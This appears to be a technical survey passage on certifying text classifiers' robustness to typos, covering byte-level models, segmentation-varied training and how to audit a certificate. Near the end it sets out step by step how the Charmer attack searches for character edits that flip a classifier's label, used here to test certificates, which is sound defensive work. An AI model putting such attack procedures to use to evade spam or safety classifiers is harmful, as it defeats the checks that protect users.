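*CANINE* (2021) introduced an encoder that takes characters as input. As *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes it, a downsampling step shortens the sequence and a deep Transformer then encodes the context. The downsampling has a fixed stride, so the cuts between blocks depend only on position. With blocks of four characters and _ for a space, the example text splits as follows:

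| Text | Blocks |
|---|---|
| the lower bound | the_, lowe, r_bo, und |
| the lozer bound | the_, loze, r_bo, und |
| the lzower bound | the_, lzow, er_b, ound |

A substitution changes one block, but an insertion changes every block from the edit to the end. If a text repeats "abcd" 50 times, inserting an x at the front turns the 50 blocks into `xabc`, 49 copies of `dabc`, and `d`. None of the original blocks remains, and the number lost grows with the length of the text. Like the badly ordered BPE dictionary, fixed blocks therefore have no finite amplification constant.

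This rules out multiplying constants, but it is less of a problem for a verifier that handles each edit position separately. Once the position is fixed, so are the locations of the cuts and the set of shifted letters, and only the inserted letter is unknown.

Fixed blocks lower accuracy somewhat, because the same word splits differently depending on where it starts. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a model with six-byte blocks averaged 51.6% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for one that learned where to split the text.

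### Cuts where the next byte is hard to predict

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues developed at Meta, groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small language model first estimates a probability p(v) for each possible next byte v, given the bytes before it. The entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

is high when many different bytes are plausible. A new patch starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. The main Transformer runs once per patch, so it spends more of its compute on the parts of the text that are hard to predict.

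An unusual letter makes the following letters harder to predict, which can add cuts. Here is an example with invented entropies and a threshold of 0.6:

| Text | Entropy at each letter | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| lower | l 2.1, o 0.9, w 0.5, e 0.3, r 0.2 | l, ower |
| lzower | l 2.1, z 0.9, o 2.4, w 1.9, e 1.1, r 0.5 | l, z, o, w, er |

The inserted z causes four patch edits. It also produces the same five pieces as the toy BPE dictionary, although BLT has no merge rules.

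Patch boundaries before an edit stay where they are, because the entropy depends only on earlier bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues call this incremental patching and note that BPE lacks it. The entropy model has 14 layers that each attend to the previous 512 bytes, so an edit can change boundaries up to about 7,000 bytes later. How a word is split into patches also depends on the text before it. The word-length bound for subword tokenizers therefore doesn't carry over, because it relies on unedited words keeping their tokens.

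For their largest model, Pagnoni and colleagues reset the entropy model's context at every line break, because repetitive text had been producing increasingly long patches. As a result, an edit that doesn't change the line breaks can move patch boundaries only up to about the end of its line.

To find out which cuts are possible, a verifier has to bound the entropy at every byte. If the whole range at a byte lies on one side of the threshold, the verifier can determine whether there is a cut. Each range that includes the threshold doubles the number of possible segmentations, so ten uncertain cuts can produce 1,024 cases. The entropy model alone, with 100 million parameters, is larger than the networks in published tests of Transformer verifiers.

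The threshold is part of the classifier too. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which improved accuracy but required more computation. A certificate computed with one threshold would not hold for the other.

BLT also adds vectors to each byte's embedding, one for each sequence of three to eight bytes that ends at that byte. Editing one byte can therefore affect up to eight embeddings, but a verifier can easily account for this because the limit is fixed.

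### Learned cuts

H-Net, the model of Hwang and colleagues, learns its cuts together with the rest of the network. A few recurrent layers process the bytes first. A routing module then compares each byte's vector q_t with the previous byte's vector k_{t−1}:

p_t = (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1})) / 2.

A new chunk starts at byte t if p_t is at least 0.5, which means the cosine is zero or negative. The main network receives only the vector at the start of each chunk.

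This rule makes the network discontinuous. If the cosine falls from 0.01 to −0.01, p_t rises from 0.495 to 0.505 and the main network receives an extra vector. A later smoothing step mixes each chunk's output with the previous one, giving the new chunk a weight of p_t. That weight is one half at the threshold, so smoothing reduces the jump without removing it. The extra vector can also influence the other chunks inside the main network. The map from byte vectors to output therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

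As with BLT, a verifier could bound every p_t and split the uncertain cuts into cases. But H-Net's recurrent layers can carry the effect of an edit to the end of the text, so there is no fixed distance beyond which the cuts are sure to stay the same. Two levels of chunking make verification harder, because moving a cut at the first level changes the input to the second routing module.

Learned cuts can sometimes be steadier than a fixed rule. Hwang and colleagues found that H-Net often still separates two words when the space between them is deleted. However, the cuts vary from one trained model to another. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) trained one H-Net with a fixed target chunk length and another with a target that rose during training. The first split "checking" after "ch", while the second kept the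 word whole. Both use the same 0.5 threshold, so the newer training method doesn't remove the discontinuity.

### Cuts at spaces

A simple grouping rule is much easier to verify. SpaceByte, a 2024 model, starts a new group after a space or punctuation mark. The misspelling "Lzower" stays in one group, and a character edit changes at most two groups, as with whitespace-separated words. A verifier can find the group boundaries from the bytes alone and treat edits that add or remove a space as separate cases. It still has to bound how much the layers before the grouping carry the edit's effect into later groups.

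Hwang and colleagues also tried this rule in H-Net. The table compares models with roughly equal compute, the largest in their experiments. The last column shows average accuracy under five kinds of character noise on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | HellaSwag with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces | 57.1% | 39.8% |
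| H-Net, one level of learned cuts | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two levels of learned cuts | 58.2% | 40.9% |

A model that cuts text at spaces does about one percentage point worse than the best model and slightly better than a model with one level of learned cuts. For someone who plans to verify the network, cuts that are easy to predict are worth that small loss.

### Accuracy under character noise

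The five kinds of noise on HellaSwag are spaces between all letters, dropped characters, random capitals, repeated characters and text entirely in capitals. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. "Kept" in the table is the share of the accuracy above 25% that remains on noisy text. Scores are comparable only between models in the same study.

| Study and model | Clean | Noisy average | Dropped characters | All capitals | Kept |
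|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang: subword, 1.3B | 58.0% | 32.3% | 30.7% | 43.0% | 22% |
| Hwang: H-Net, two levels, 1.6B | 62.2% | 40.9% | 34.7% | 61.7% | 43% |
| Dang: Llama 3.2 design, 1.5B | 49.0% | 27.7% | 26.6% | 29.6% | 11% |
| Dang: H-Net, rising target, 1.3B | 54.9% | 31.6% | 28.7% | 39.7% | 22% |
| Pagnoni: Llama 3 design, 8B | 79.1% | 56.9% | 53.8% | 72.9% | 59% |
| Pagnoni: BLT, 8B | 80.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% | 77.3% | 71% |
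| Pagnoni: Llama 3.1, 8B, 16 times the data | 80.7% | 64.3% | 57.3% | 76.5% | 71% |

The byte-level models do better than subword models trained on similar amounts of data, but in the study by Hwang and colleagues, the two kinds of capitalization noise account for about four fifths of the gain. A normalizer that lowercases the text would remove that noise before the text reached a subword model. The gain is 4 points for dropped characters, which are closer to the edits in a certificate.

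The May 2026 comparison by Dang and colleagues is weaker evidence than the doubled "kept" figure suggests. Both models are close to guessing on noisy text, and the subword baseline is poor even on clean text. Their smaller, 770-million-parameter Llama model scored 38.3% on clean HellaSwag, while the 760-million-parameter subword model of Hwang and colleagues scored 54.5% after training on an equally large sample of the same web dataset.

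Llama 3.1 matched BLT's noisy average after training on far more data, so a model doesn't need byte input to reach this level of robustness.

Byte input doesn't guarantee better robustness. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted existing subword models into H-Nets. They first trained each new model to imitate the original's embeddings, predictions and token boundaries, and then to generate bytes. They measured robustness as the share of above-chance accuracy the model kept. For Llama 3.2 3B, this fell from 60% in the original to 59% after the first step and 55% after the second. For Qwen3 4B, it fell from 68% to 66% and then to 53%.

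Bao and colleagues traced part of the problem to where their model cut text into chunks. It almost always ended a chunk just before a space, so putting spaces between all the letters made every letter its own chunk. Penalizing such cuts during training narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5%.

They also fine-tuned the subword Llama and the H-Net from the first step on noisy HellaSwag questions. The H-Net had the higher average on noisy questions, 59.0% to the subword model's 57.2%. The whole advantage came from spaced-out letters and all-capitals text. On dropped and repeated characters, the subword model was ahead by 1 and 2 points respectively.

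CANINE's advantage in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* was also limited to character noise. When the noise deleted 10% of the words instead, CANINE and the three subword models all kept between 85% and 90% of their score.

### From robustness to a certificate

These figures are all averages over random noise, so they provide no guarantee against the worst edit to a particular text. There appears to be no published certificate for ByT5, CANINE, BLT, H-Net or any model derived from them.

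Exhaustive checking at radius 1 and random deletion would work unmodified on these models, as they do on subword models. BLT and H-Net make their cuts incrementally, so exhaustive checking can reuse all results from before the edit.

A byte-level model might help most when the deletion method removes single characters, because it may handle the gaps better than a subword model. But the method has to delete at least half the characters, far more than the 10% noise at which CANINE did well, so the benefit would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

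### Keeping the tokenizer and building embeddings from bytes

In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) proposes keeping the tokenizer but replacing the learned table of token embeddings. Each token gets a fixed vector with one coordinate for each combination of byte value and position. For a token of L bytes, the L coordinates that match its bytes and their positions are 1/√L, and the rest are zero. A learned linear map then converts the vector to the size the network needs.

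If two tokens are both L bytes long and differ in k bytes, the cosine between their fixed vectors is (L − k)/L. The cosine for "separate" and the misspelling "seperate" is 7/8. In an ordinary embedding table, the vectors for two such spellings can be unrelated.

This similarity applies in full only if both spellings are single tokens. The toy dictionary splits "lozer" into `lo`, `z` and `er`. The vector for `lo` shares two entries with the vector for `lower`, so their cosine is 0.63. The vectors for `z` and `er` share no entries with the vector for `lower`, so their cosines with it are zero. The letters in `er` don't match because they are in positions 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 5.

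The byte-based embeddings reduce the ERP distance by only 16%. All the fixed vectors have length 1, so inserting `z` and `er` adds 1 each. Replacing `lower` with `lo` adds 0.86, for a total of 2.86. With three unrelated vectors of length 1, the total would be 3.41. The number of tokens still rises from one to three, and the amplification constant stays the same.

Shravan tested the method on a model with 124 million parameters, using 110 pairs of prompts with and without a typo. The most likely next token stayed the same for 61 pairs with the new embeddings and for 52 with ordinary ones. The typos increased the number of tokens by 8% on average in both cases. The test used only one trained model of each kind, so a difference of nine pairs is weak evidence that the new embeddings make predictions more robust to typos.

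The method also gives some different words similar vectors. "Compute" and "commute" have a cosine similarity of 0.86, and "now" and "not" have 0.67. A classifier of film reviews would have to learn to tell such pairs apart in its later layers.

### When the replacement is worth it

For English text with an ordinary pre-tokenizer, switching to bytes currently does little to help certify robustness. The practical methods for large models already work with a subword tokenizer, and the deterministic methods can't yet handle large models, whether byte-level or subword.

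The case for byte-level models is stronger for text without spaces, where a subword tokenizer's word-length bound helps little. On a Chinese test of pronoun resolution, Hwang and colleagues measured accuracies of 59.9% for a subword model, 62.9% for H-Net with SpaceByte's cutting rule and 66.3% for H-Net with two levels of learned cuts. SpaceByte's rule cuts at nearly every Chinese character, so the byte groups stay short and predictable even without spaces.

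Byte input is also worth considering for a small classifier intended for deterministic verification. The best candidates are models that leave bytes ungrouped, group them in fixed blocks or split them at spaces, because a verifier can work out the groups in advance. The extra compute is manageable for messages of a few hundred characters, but *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* describes byte-level models as less efficient to train than subword models.

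Converting an existing model avoids most of the compute needed to train one from scratch. Bao and colleagues needed 125 billion bytes of text and a single machine with eight GPUs, and their converted models kept over 92% of the originals' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But the converted models learn where to cut text into groups, and learned cuts are among the hardest to verify. A team that wants a deterministic certificate would do better to train a smaller model with predictable groups.

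## Training models on varied segmentations

If a typo changes a classifier's label, every sound method gives a certified radius of zero, and only a change to the model can raise it. Some researchers train subword models on several segmentations of each text, so "lower" appears sometimes as `lower` and sometimes as `lo`, `w`, `er`. This works well against unusual tokenizations of the same string, but only part of the benefit carries over to typos.

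### Re-segmenting a string and editing it

Re-segmenting a string changes its tokens but not its characters. A character-level certificate instead covers edits to the characters, after which the tokenizer returns the canonical tokenization of the new string.

Neither kind of robustness implies the other. Suppose a classifier decodes its tokens to text and outputs "spam" if the text contains a z. It gives all seven spellings of "lower" the same label, but gives "lozer" a different one. The earlier spam classifier adds 1 per multi-letter token and subtracts 0.2 per single letter. It keeps its label for all 281 neighbours of "lower", but changes it if "lower" is split into five single letters.

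Training on re-segmentations of a word also leaves out tokens that typos introduce. Of the 281 neighbours, 231 contain a letter other than l, o, w, e or r, and therefore a token that no segmentation of "lower" contains. A typo can introduce such a token even without adding a new letter. Altıntaş and colleagues show that Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits "doctro" into `do`, `ct`, `ro`. No segmentation of "doctor" contains `ro`.

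Training on varied segmentations may still help, because the tokens of "lozer" are three token edits from the single token `lower` but only one from the segmentation `lo`, `w`, `er`. If a model gave every segmentation of a text the same label, one could certify it on single-character tokens, where one single-byte edit is one token edit, and the amplification constant would no longer matter. Training makes the labels more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match for every text, so a certificate can't assume that they do.

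Robustness to re-segmentation helps more directly when a certificate covers all spellings of each edited text, because fewer non-canonical spellings then change the label.

### Three ways to vary the segmentation

Kudo designed the unigram tokenizer partly for this kind of training, since its token probabilities make it easy to sample segmentations. In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) sampled BPE segmentations by skipping merges at random. At each step, their tokenizer lists the merges that apply, drops each one with probability p, and carries out the highest-ranked merge left, stopping when there are none. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary BPE, and p = 1 gives single characters. Provilkov and colleagues usually trained with p = 0.1 and used ordinary BPE afterwards.

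*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction. It starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random, and replaces it with a random pair of vocabulary tokens that spell the same text. It repeats this for a set number of steps, by default one for every ten tokens. If the chosen token can't be split, that step does nothing. The method needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any subword tokenizer.

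Steger and colleagues found two flaws in StochasTok. It produces some segmentations more often than others with the same number of splits, and it can't reach some at all. For example, it never splits "revolution" into `re`, `vol`, `ution` if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because no sequence of two-way splits leads there. They propose two replacements:

- StochasTok-Uni keeps StochasTok's distribution of splits per token, but then chooses uniformly among all spellings of the token with that many splits.
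- Uniform-K chooses uniformly among the tokenizations of the whole text that have a given number of splits, including ones that cut across the original token boundaries.

For the single word "lower" and the toy dictionary, the chances of each spelling are:

| Spelling | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 | StochasTok, three steps | Uniform-K, three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 78.7% | 0% | 0% |
| low, er | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
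| low, e, r | 8.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| lo, w, er | 1.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| lo, w, e, r | 0.9% | 33.3% | 50% |
| l, o, w, er | 0.9% | 16.7% | 50% |
| l, o, w, e, r | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

StochasTok produces `lo`, `w`, `e`, `r` twice as often as `l`, `o`, `w`, `er` because two orders of splitting lead to the first and only one to the second. With BPE-dropout, most training examples still contain the canonical token.

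### Robustness to other tokenizations

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most t's. They then compared its accuracy on canonical tokenizations with its accuracy on tokenizations drawn uniformly from all possible ones:

| Fine-tuning | Splits per token in training | Accuracy, canonical | Change on random tokenizations |
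|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | −0.1 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training on enough splits almost eliminates the loss and hardly changes canonical accuracy. The choice of scheme matters mainly when there are few splits.

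Steger and colleagues estimated worst-case accuracy by searching for a tokenization of each question that makes the model answer wrongly. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy under this search fell from 94% to 6.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, it was 69.6%. The search examines only a small part of the possible tokenizations, so true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

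Varying the segmentation in pretraining as well as fine-tuning helps further. On a second set of spelling tasks, a 50-million-parameter model with only ordinary training scored 7% under the search. Uniform-K fine-tuning raised this to 43%, and to 71% if pretraining had also used StochasTok. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary accuracy for small BERT models. BPE-dropout usually worked best when used in both stages, but when used only in fine-tuning, it could do worse than no dropout if data were scarce.

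If a model can't be fine-tuned, including randomly segmented examples in the prompt gives some protection. Steger and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model under the search. It scored 18.8% when the prompt contained five solved examples with canonical tokens, and 45% to 51% with randomly segmented examples.

### A bound that grows with the square root

Steger and colleagues also prove a theorem about re-segmentation. For each text, take the largest change in the model's output that any tokenization within k token edits can cause. The average of this quantity over all texts is the adversarial risk, and the theorem bounds it by

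γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k.

W is the embedding matrix, d is the size of an embedding, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights of the other layers. The theorem assumes a one-layer Transformer, bounded embeddings, and activation functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The square root appears because the proof represents each token as a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token changes its column by a vector of length √2, so replacing k tokens changes the whole matrix by at most √(2k). Quadrupling the number of token edits therefore only doubles the bound.

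Several things prevent this from being a certificate for typos:

- The theorem covers only tokenizations of the same string. The proof sets the tokenizer aside, so it contains no limit on how many tokens a character edit changes.
- The bound is an average over texts, and a particular text may exceed it.
- It limits how far the output moves without comparing that distance with the margin, so it doesn't show that any label stays the same.
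- The proof assumes that k token edits change at most k positions. Splitting one token moves every later token one place along, which can change far more than k columns.

The last point is a problem even for re-segmentation, because most re-segmentations change the number of tokens. It would also exclude all 281 one-character edits of "lower", since each has at least two tokens.

In the proof, C₁ also contains the number of tokens in the text, which the theorem's statement leaves out, so the bound gets weaker as texts get longer. Training affects the formula only through the sizes of the weights, so the theorem doesn't show that varied segmentations make a model more robust, and the evidence for that is experimental.

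### Instruction-tuned models

Some large models cope with unusual tokenizations without any special training. In *Broken Tokens?*, from June 2025, Zheng and colleagues gave three models random and character-level tokenizations of 20 English benchmarks. The models kept these shares of their original performance:

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
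| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

To find when this ability appears, Zheng and colleagues compared versions of the same models from successive training stages. Models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text when given a prompt split into single characters. Most of the improvement came with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. The improvement depended on a marked boundary between instruction and response. In a smaller Llama model, 79% of the generated words were common English words after normal instruction tuning, compared with 7% when the training data lacked the markers.

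Instruction tuning seems to change how the model generates text more than how it interprets its input. The pretrained Llama model correctly repeated re-segmented words 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 92.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model recognizes the words but treats them as misspellings and imitates the errors. Both models were close to chance at telling a re-segmented word from a misspelled one.

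A classifier doesn't have to generate text, so it may not need instruction tuning for this. But Steger and colleagues' Llama model lost 29.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning on one narrow task. That model was smaller and the task depended on individual letters, so the two results don't contradict each other. Anyone who fine-tunes a classifier should still measure its robustness afterwards instead of relying on figures for the original model.

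The English results don't carry over evenly to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. On random tokenizations, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Most of the loss remained when the random tokenization had about as many tokens as the canonical one, so longer inputs are not the main cause.

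They call fine-tuning on many tokenizations an effective remedy, but their results give little support for this. After training on 30 differently segmented copies of each English question, Qwen's accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical tokenizations and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones. The relative loss from canonical to random tokenizations stayed at about 8.6%. Training on 30 identical copies with canonical tokens already gave 81.2% and 73.7%. The training set had only 1,116 questions, compared with 10,000 in the experiments of Steger and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference in results.

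### What carries over to typos

The best evidence that re-segmentation helps with real edits comes from translation. Provilkov and colleagues gave each word in the test sentences a 10% chance of having one character deleted, inserted or substituted. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the models had trained on artificial misspellings.

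| Translation | Ordinary BPE, clean | Ordinary BPE, misspelled | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| German to English | 32.7 | 29.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| English to French, 4 million pairs | 33.4 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 32.1 |
| English to French, 16 million pairs | 34.4 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

Misspellings lowered the ordinary models' scores by about 3 points and the BPE-dropout models' scores by about 2. Training on varied segmentations therefore reduced the drop by roughly a third.

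The evidence for StochasTok is thinner. Sims and colleagues leave tests of robustness to spelling mistakes for future work. Steger and colleagues tested their small pretrained model on Altıntaş and colleagues' TokSuite benchmark, using canonical tokenizations. StochasTok pretraining raised accuracy on keyboard errors from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on web search queries from 35% to 24% and overall from 37.5% to 36.2%. The gain on keyboard errors appears to be five questions out of 41.

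### Matching the training noise to the certificate

For smoothing, the practical rule is to fine-tune the base classifier on text altered by the same noise that the certificate uses. If that noise deletes words before the ordinary tokenizer runs, the classifier receives canonical tokenizations of texts with missing words. BPE-dropout and StochasTok mostly produce inputs that never occur in the smoothing vote. Training should therefore delete words at the same rate as certification, join the remaining words in the same way and leave the tokenizer unchanged, as Huang and colleagues do for CERT-ED. If the deletion rate depends on text length, as in AdaptDel, training should use the same formula.

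Training on one kind of noise is a poor substitute for training on another. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, for instance, training sentence-vector models with added character noise helped only against character noise.

Better accuracy on the altered copies gives a larger certificate. At a deletion rate of 90%, vote shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give a radius of 2 words. If fine-tuning raises the top share to 0.95, the radius becomes 5. Deleting more words also raises the limit on the radius, but the training data for a classifier trained at 90% rarely includes texts with 95% of their words missing. The classifier needs fine-tuning again at 95% for a fair comparison of the two radii.

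## Checking a certificate that someone presents

A reviewer can check a certificate in four steps: restate the claim in terms of characters, compare the certified classifier with the deployed one, recompute the radius, and attack the classifier within that radius. The first two steps take little computation and are often enough to reject a claim.

### Restating the claim in characters

The reviewer first writes down the unit of editing, the permitted operations and the alphabet. The claim should also specify whether edits happen before or after normalization, and whether the adversary submits text or token IDs. The reviewer then converts the radius to characters using the rules given earlier. If a detail is missing, the safe choice is to assume the option that gives the smallest radius.

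Averages over many texts need the same care. *AdaptDel* assigns a radius of 0 to every text the classifier mislabels, so its mean radius reflects accuracy as well as robustness. Averaging only over correctly labelled texts would give a higher figure for the same classifier. "Certified accuracy" is also hard to interpret unless the radius is stated. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 90.2%, but this counts every correctly labelled text that has a certificate, however small the radius.

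### Comparing the certified classifier with the deployed one

A certificate applies to one exact function from text to label, so the deployed system must have the same normalizer, pre-tokenizer, merge table, library version, truncation length and network weights as the certified one. If the classifier is smoothed, the deployed system must also use the same deletion rate and the same rule for joining the remaining words, and it must run the vote.

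A better test than comparing merge tables is to run the same strings through both systems and compare the token numbers and scores. Comparing merge tables is not enough because software can apply similar rules differently, as Nidhögg found for Llama 3. Good test strings include doubled spaces, accented letters in both Unicode encodings, long numbers, and texts just over the length limit.

The alphabet that the certificate covers needs a separate check. The LipsLev classifiers of Abad Rocamora and colleagues convert capitals to lower case and have embeddings only for characters that occur in their dataset. A deployed version would need a rule for handling every other character, and the certificate would have to account for that rule.

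### Recomputing the radius

For a smoothed classifier, the reviewer should ask for the vote counts, because the radius formula requires confidence limits rather than raw vote shares. *AdaptDel* uses Clopper–Pearson limits, which come directly from the binomial distribution. It assigns half of the total error probability to each of the two limits, because both come from the same sample.

The deletion rate gives a quick plausibility check. At a rate of 90%, for example, the formula allows a radius of at most 6 edits, even for a unanimous vote, so any larger radius must be a mistake.

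The 95% confidence level applies to one certifying run on one text. If someone repeats the run 20 times and reports the largest radius, the chance that at least one run was wrong can be as high as 64%. Similarly, if someone certifies 1,000 texts, up to 50 of the certificates could be wrong on average. Being 95% confident that all 1,000 are correct requires an error probability of 0.005% per text. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies agree, this stricter requirement reduces the lower limit only from about 94.3% to 93.4%, and the radius at a deletion rate of 90% is still 5.

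For a deterministic certificate, the reviewer recomputes the margin and the bound from the weights. The reviewer also needs to check the theorem behind the bound, ideally on a network small enough to solve by hand. The problem with LipsLev's constant for insertions and deletions appears in a 19-letter example, but not in the published totals.

### Searching for a counterexample with Charmer

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu et al., 2024) describes Charmer, an attack that searches for harmful character edits. Charmer first adds an empty symbol before, between and after the characters, so "lower" becomes _l_o_w_e_r_. Every single-character edit then replaces one symbol. Replacing an empty symbol with a letter inserts that letter, and replacing a letter with an empty symbol deletes it.

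Charmer measures how close each edited text is to a wrong label by subtracting the true label's score from the highest score of any other label. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Put a space at each position in turn and record the result. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this did the most damage.
3. Try every character in the alphabet at those positions, as well as deletion.
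4. Keep the most damaging text. If its label is still correct, start again from that text.

For a 200-character message and 95 possible characters, each round of Charmer takes 401 + 20 × 96 = 2,321 runs of the classifier. Two rounds take about 4,600 runs, compared with 716 million for checking every text within two edits. However, Charmer keeps only one text per round, so it may miss a pair of edits that changes the label only when both are made.

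On a BERT classifier for AG-News, Charmer changed 98.5% of the correct labels, with 3.7 character edits on average. DeepWordBug, the character attack in the CERT-ED experiments, changed 60.5% and needed 11.8 edits on average. An audit that uses only DeepWordBug is therefore a weak test. The Charmer result also rules out some claims, such as that at least half of the correctly labelled texts have a radius of 10 characters on this classifier. If they did, Charmer's average number of edits would have to be higher.

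The attack must be allowed every edit that the claim covers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran their attack, Charmer, against a defence that replaces words with codes for clusters of words. Earlier tests of such defences had restricted the attacker in five ways, such as forbidding changes to the first and last letters of each word. Under all five restrictions, Charmer succeeded against 0.96% of texts. When only the rule that edits must use lowercase English letters was dropped, it succeeded against 98.09%, and when all five were dropped, 100%. Charmer normally uses only characters found in the evaluation dataset, so testing a claim about all of Unicode requires adding others, such as Cyrillic lookalikes.

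### Interpreting a successful attack

A single text inside the radius with a different label refutes a deterministic certificate. It also casts doubt on every other certificate from the same program, since either the proof or the code must be wrong.

For a smoothed certificate, the attack has to target the vote, because changing the base classifier's label on the full text doesn't show that the vote would change. With 100 copies per candidate, one round on the 200-character message takes about 232,000 classifier runs, or four minutes at 1,000 texts per second. An attack that compares thousands of small votes will tend to select texts that did badly by chance. The reviewer should therefore repeat the vote on the selected text with several thousand new copies. The certificate is wrong for that text only if the other label still leads by more than sampling error can explain.

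Even a confirmed failure may be within the stated error probability. In a random sample of 200 texts, a confidence level of 95% allows an average of 10 wrong certificates, and 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the radius formula is conservative, so real failures should be much rarer than 5%, and even two or three would be a good reason to look for a bug.

### Bracketing the true robustness

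A certificate and a successful attack together bound a text's true radius. If a text has a certified radius of 2 and Charmer changes its label with 5 edits, the true radius is 2, 3 or 4. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove robustness, and a text without a certificate may still be robust.

Likewise, for a whole dataset, the share of texts that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the share still correct after the attack is an upper limit. For the LipsLev classifier on AG-News, these limits are 38.80% and 62.20% at one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked every edit and found that the true robust accuracy is 62.07%, so nearly all of the gap between the limits comes from the certificate. Across their 12 combinations of dataset and norm, the upper limit from Charmer was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the true value.

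At two edits the limits are much further apart, and exhaustive checking takes too long to find the true value. The gap in LipsLev's proof also makes its lower limits less certain.

Attack results put an upper limit on certified accuracy before anyone computes a certificate. An ordinary BERT classifier labelled 92.4% of SST-2 sentences correctly, and Charmer changed 64.0% of those labels with one edit. No sound method could therefore certify this classifier as both correct and robust to one edit on more than about 33% of the sentences. Training on Charmer's edits raised this limit to about 69% but lowered accuracy on unedited sentences to 87.2%.

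### Three faults that a single example can reveal

A certificate for word substitutions doesn't establish robustness to all typos, even if it is presented that way. Inserting one space inside a word produces a text that the certificate doesn't cover at any radius.

A certificate may present a radius in model tokens as if it were in characters. To check for this, the reviewer can tokenize every text within one character edit of the input and look for one that is more token edits away than the radius allows. For example, "lzower" is one character edit from "lower" but more than 4 token edits away, so it falls outside a radius of 4 tokens.

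If a certificate's bounds assume a fixed number of tokens, a single typo that changes that number is enough to show that the bounds don't cover every character edit. Padding every text to the same length doesn't solve this if the verifier allows changes only at the original token's position.

### The dispute over Text-CRS

Text-CRS certifies in embedding space, and it is disputed whether its certificates cover any edits at all. It represents each text as a list of n word vectors, padding shorter texts and cutting longer ones. To model a deletion, it replaces the word's vector with padding, then moves the padding to the end and every later word forward one place. The certificate limits both the number of replaced vectors and the total number of places that vectors move. Zhang and colleagues write that a deletion radius of 2 means up to two words can be deleted, but their theorem also requires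 the total movement to stay within its limit.

CERT-ED shows in an appendix that the second limit is too small. Suppose a text fills all n places and someone deletes its first word. The other n − 1 words each move one place and the padding moves n − 1 places, which makes 2(n − 1) in total. The limit on movement is n times the difference between the top two vote shares, so it is at most n. For a 200-word text, the deletion requires 398 places of movement and the certificate allows at most 200. The certificate can cover every one-word deletion only if n is at most 2, so CERT-ED gives Text-CRS an edit radius of 0 for longer texts.

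This is correct for the published certificate when the text has no padding. If a 43-word text is padded to 200 places, the padding that replaces the first word only has to move to place 43. The total is then 84, which is allowed if the vote is clear enough.

The deletion certificate can also be repaired. Text-CRS shuffles the whole text uniformly at random before classifying each copy. "The lower bound" and "bound the lower" produce the same shuffled copies equally often, so word order can't affect the vote and the limit on movement is unnecessary. Suppose each copy loses every word with probability 0.7 and the top label has 95% of the vote. Any six words are all missing from 0.7⁶, or 11.8%, of the copies, and these copies look just like copies of the text without those words. Even if all the opposing votes were among them, the other labels would have only 5/11.8, or 42%, of the vote after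 the deletion. The top label therefore stays the same after any six deletions, provided the text was not truncated to fit.

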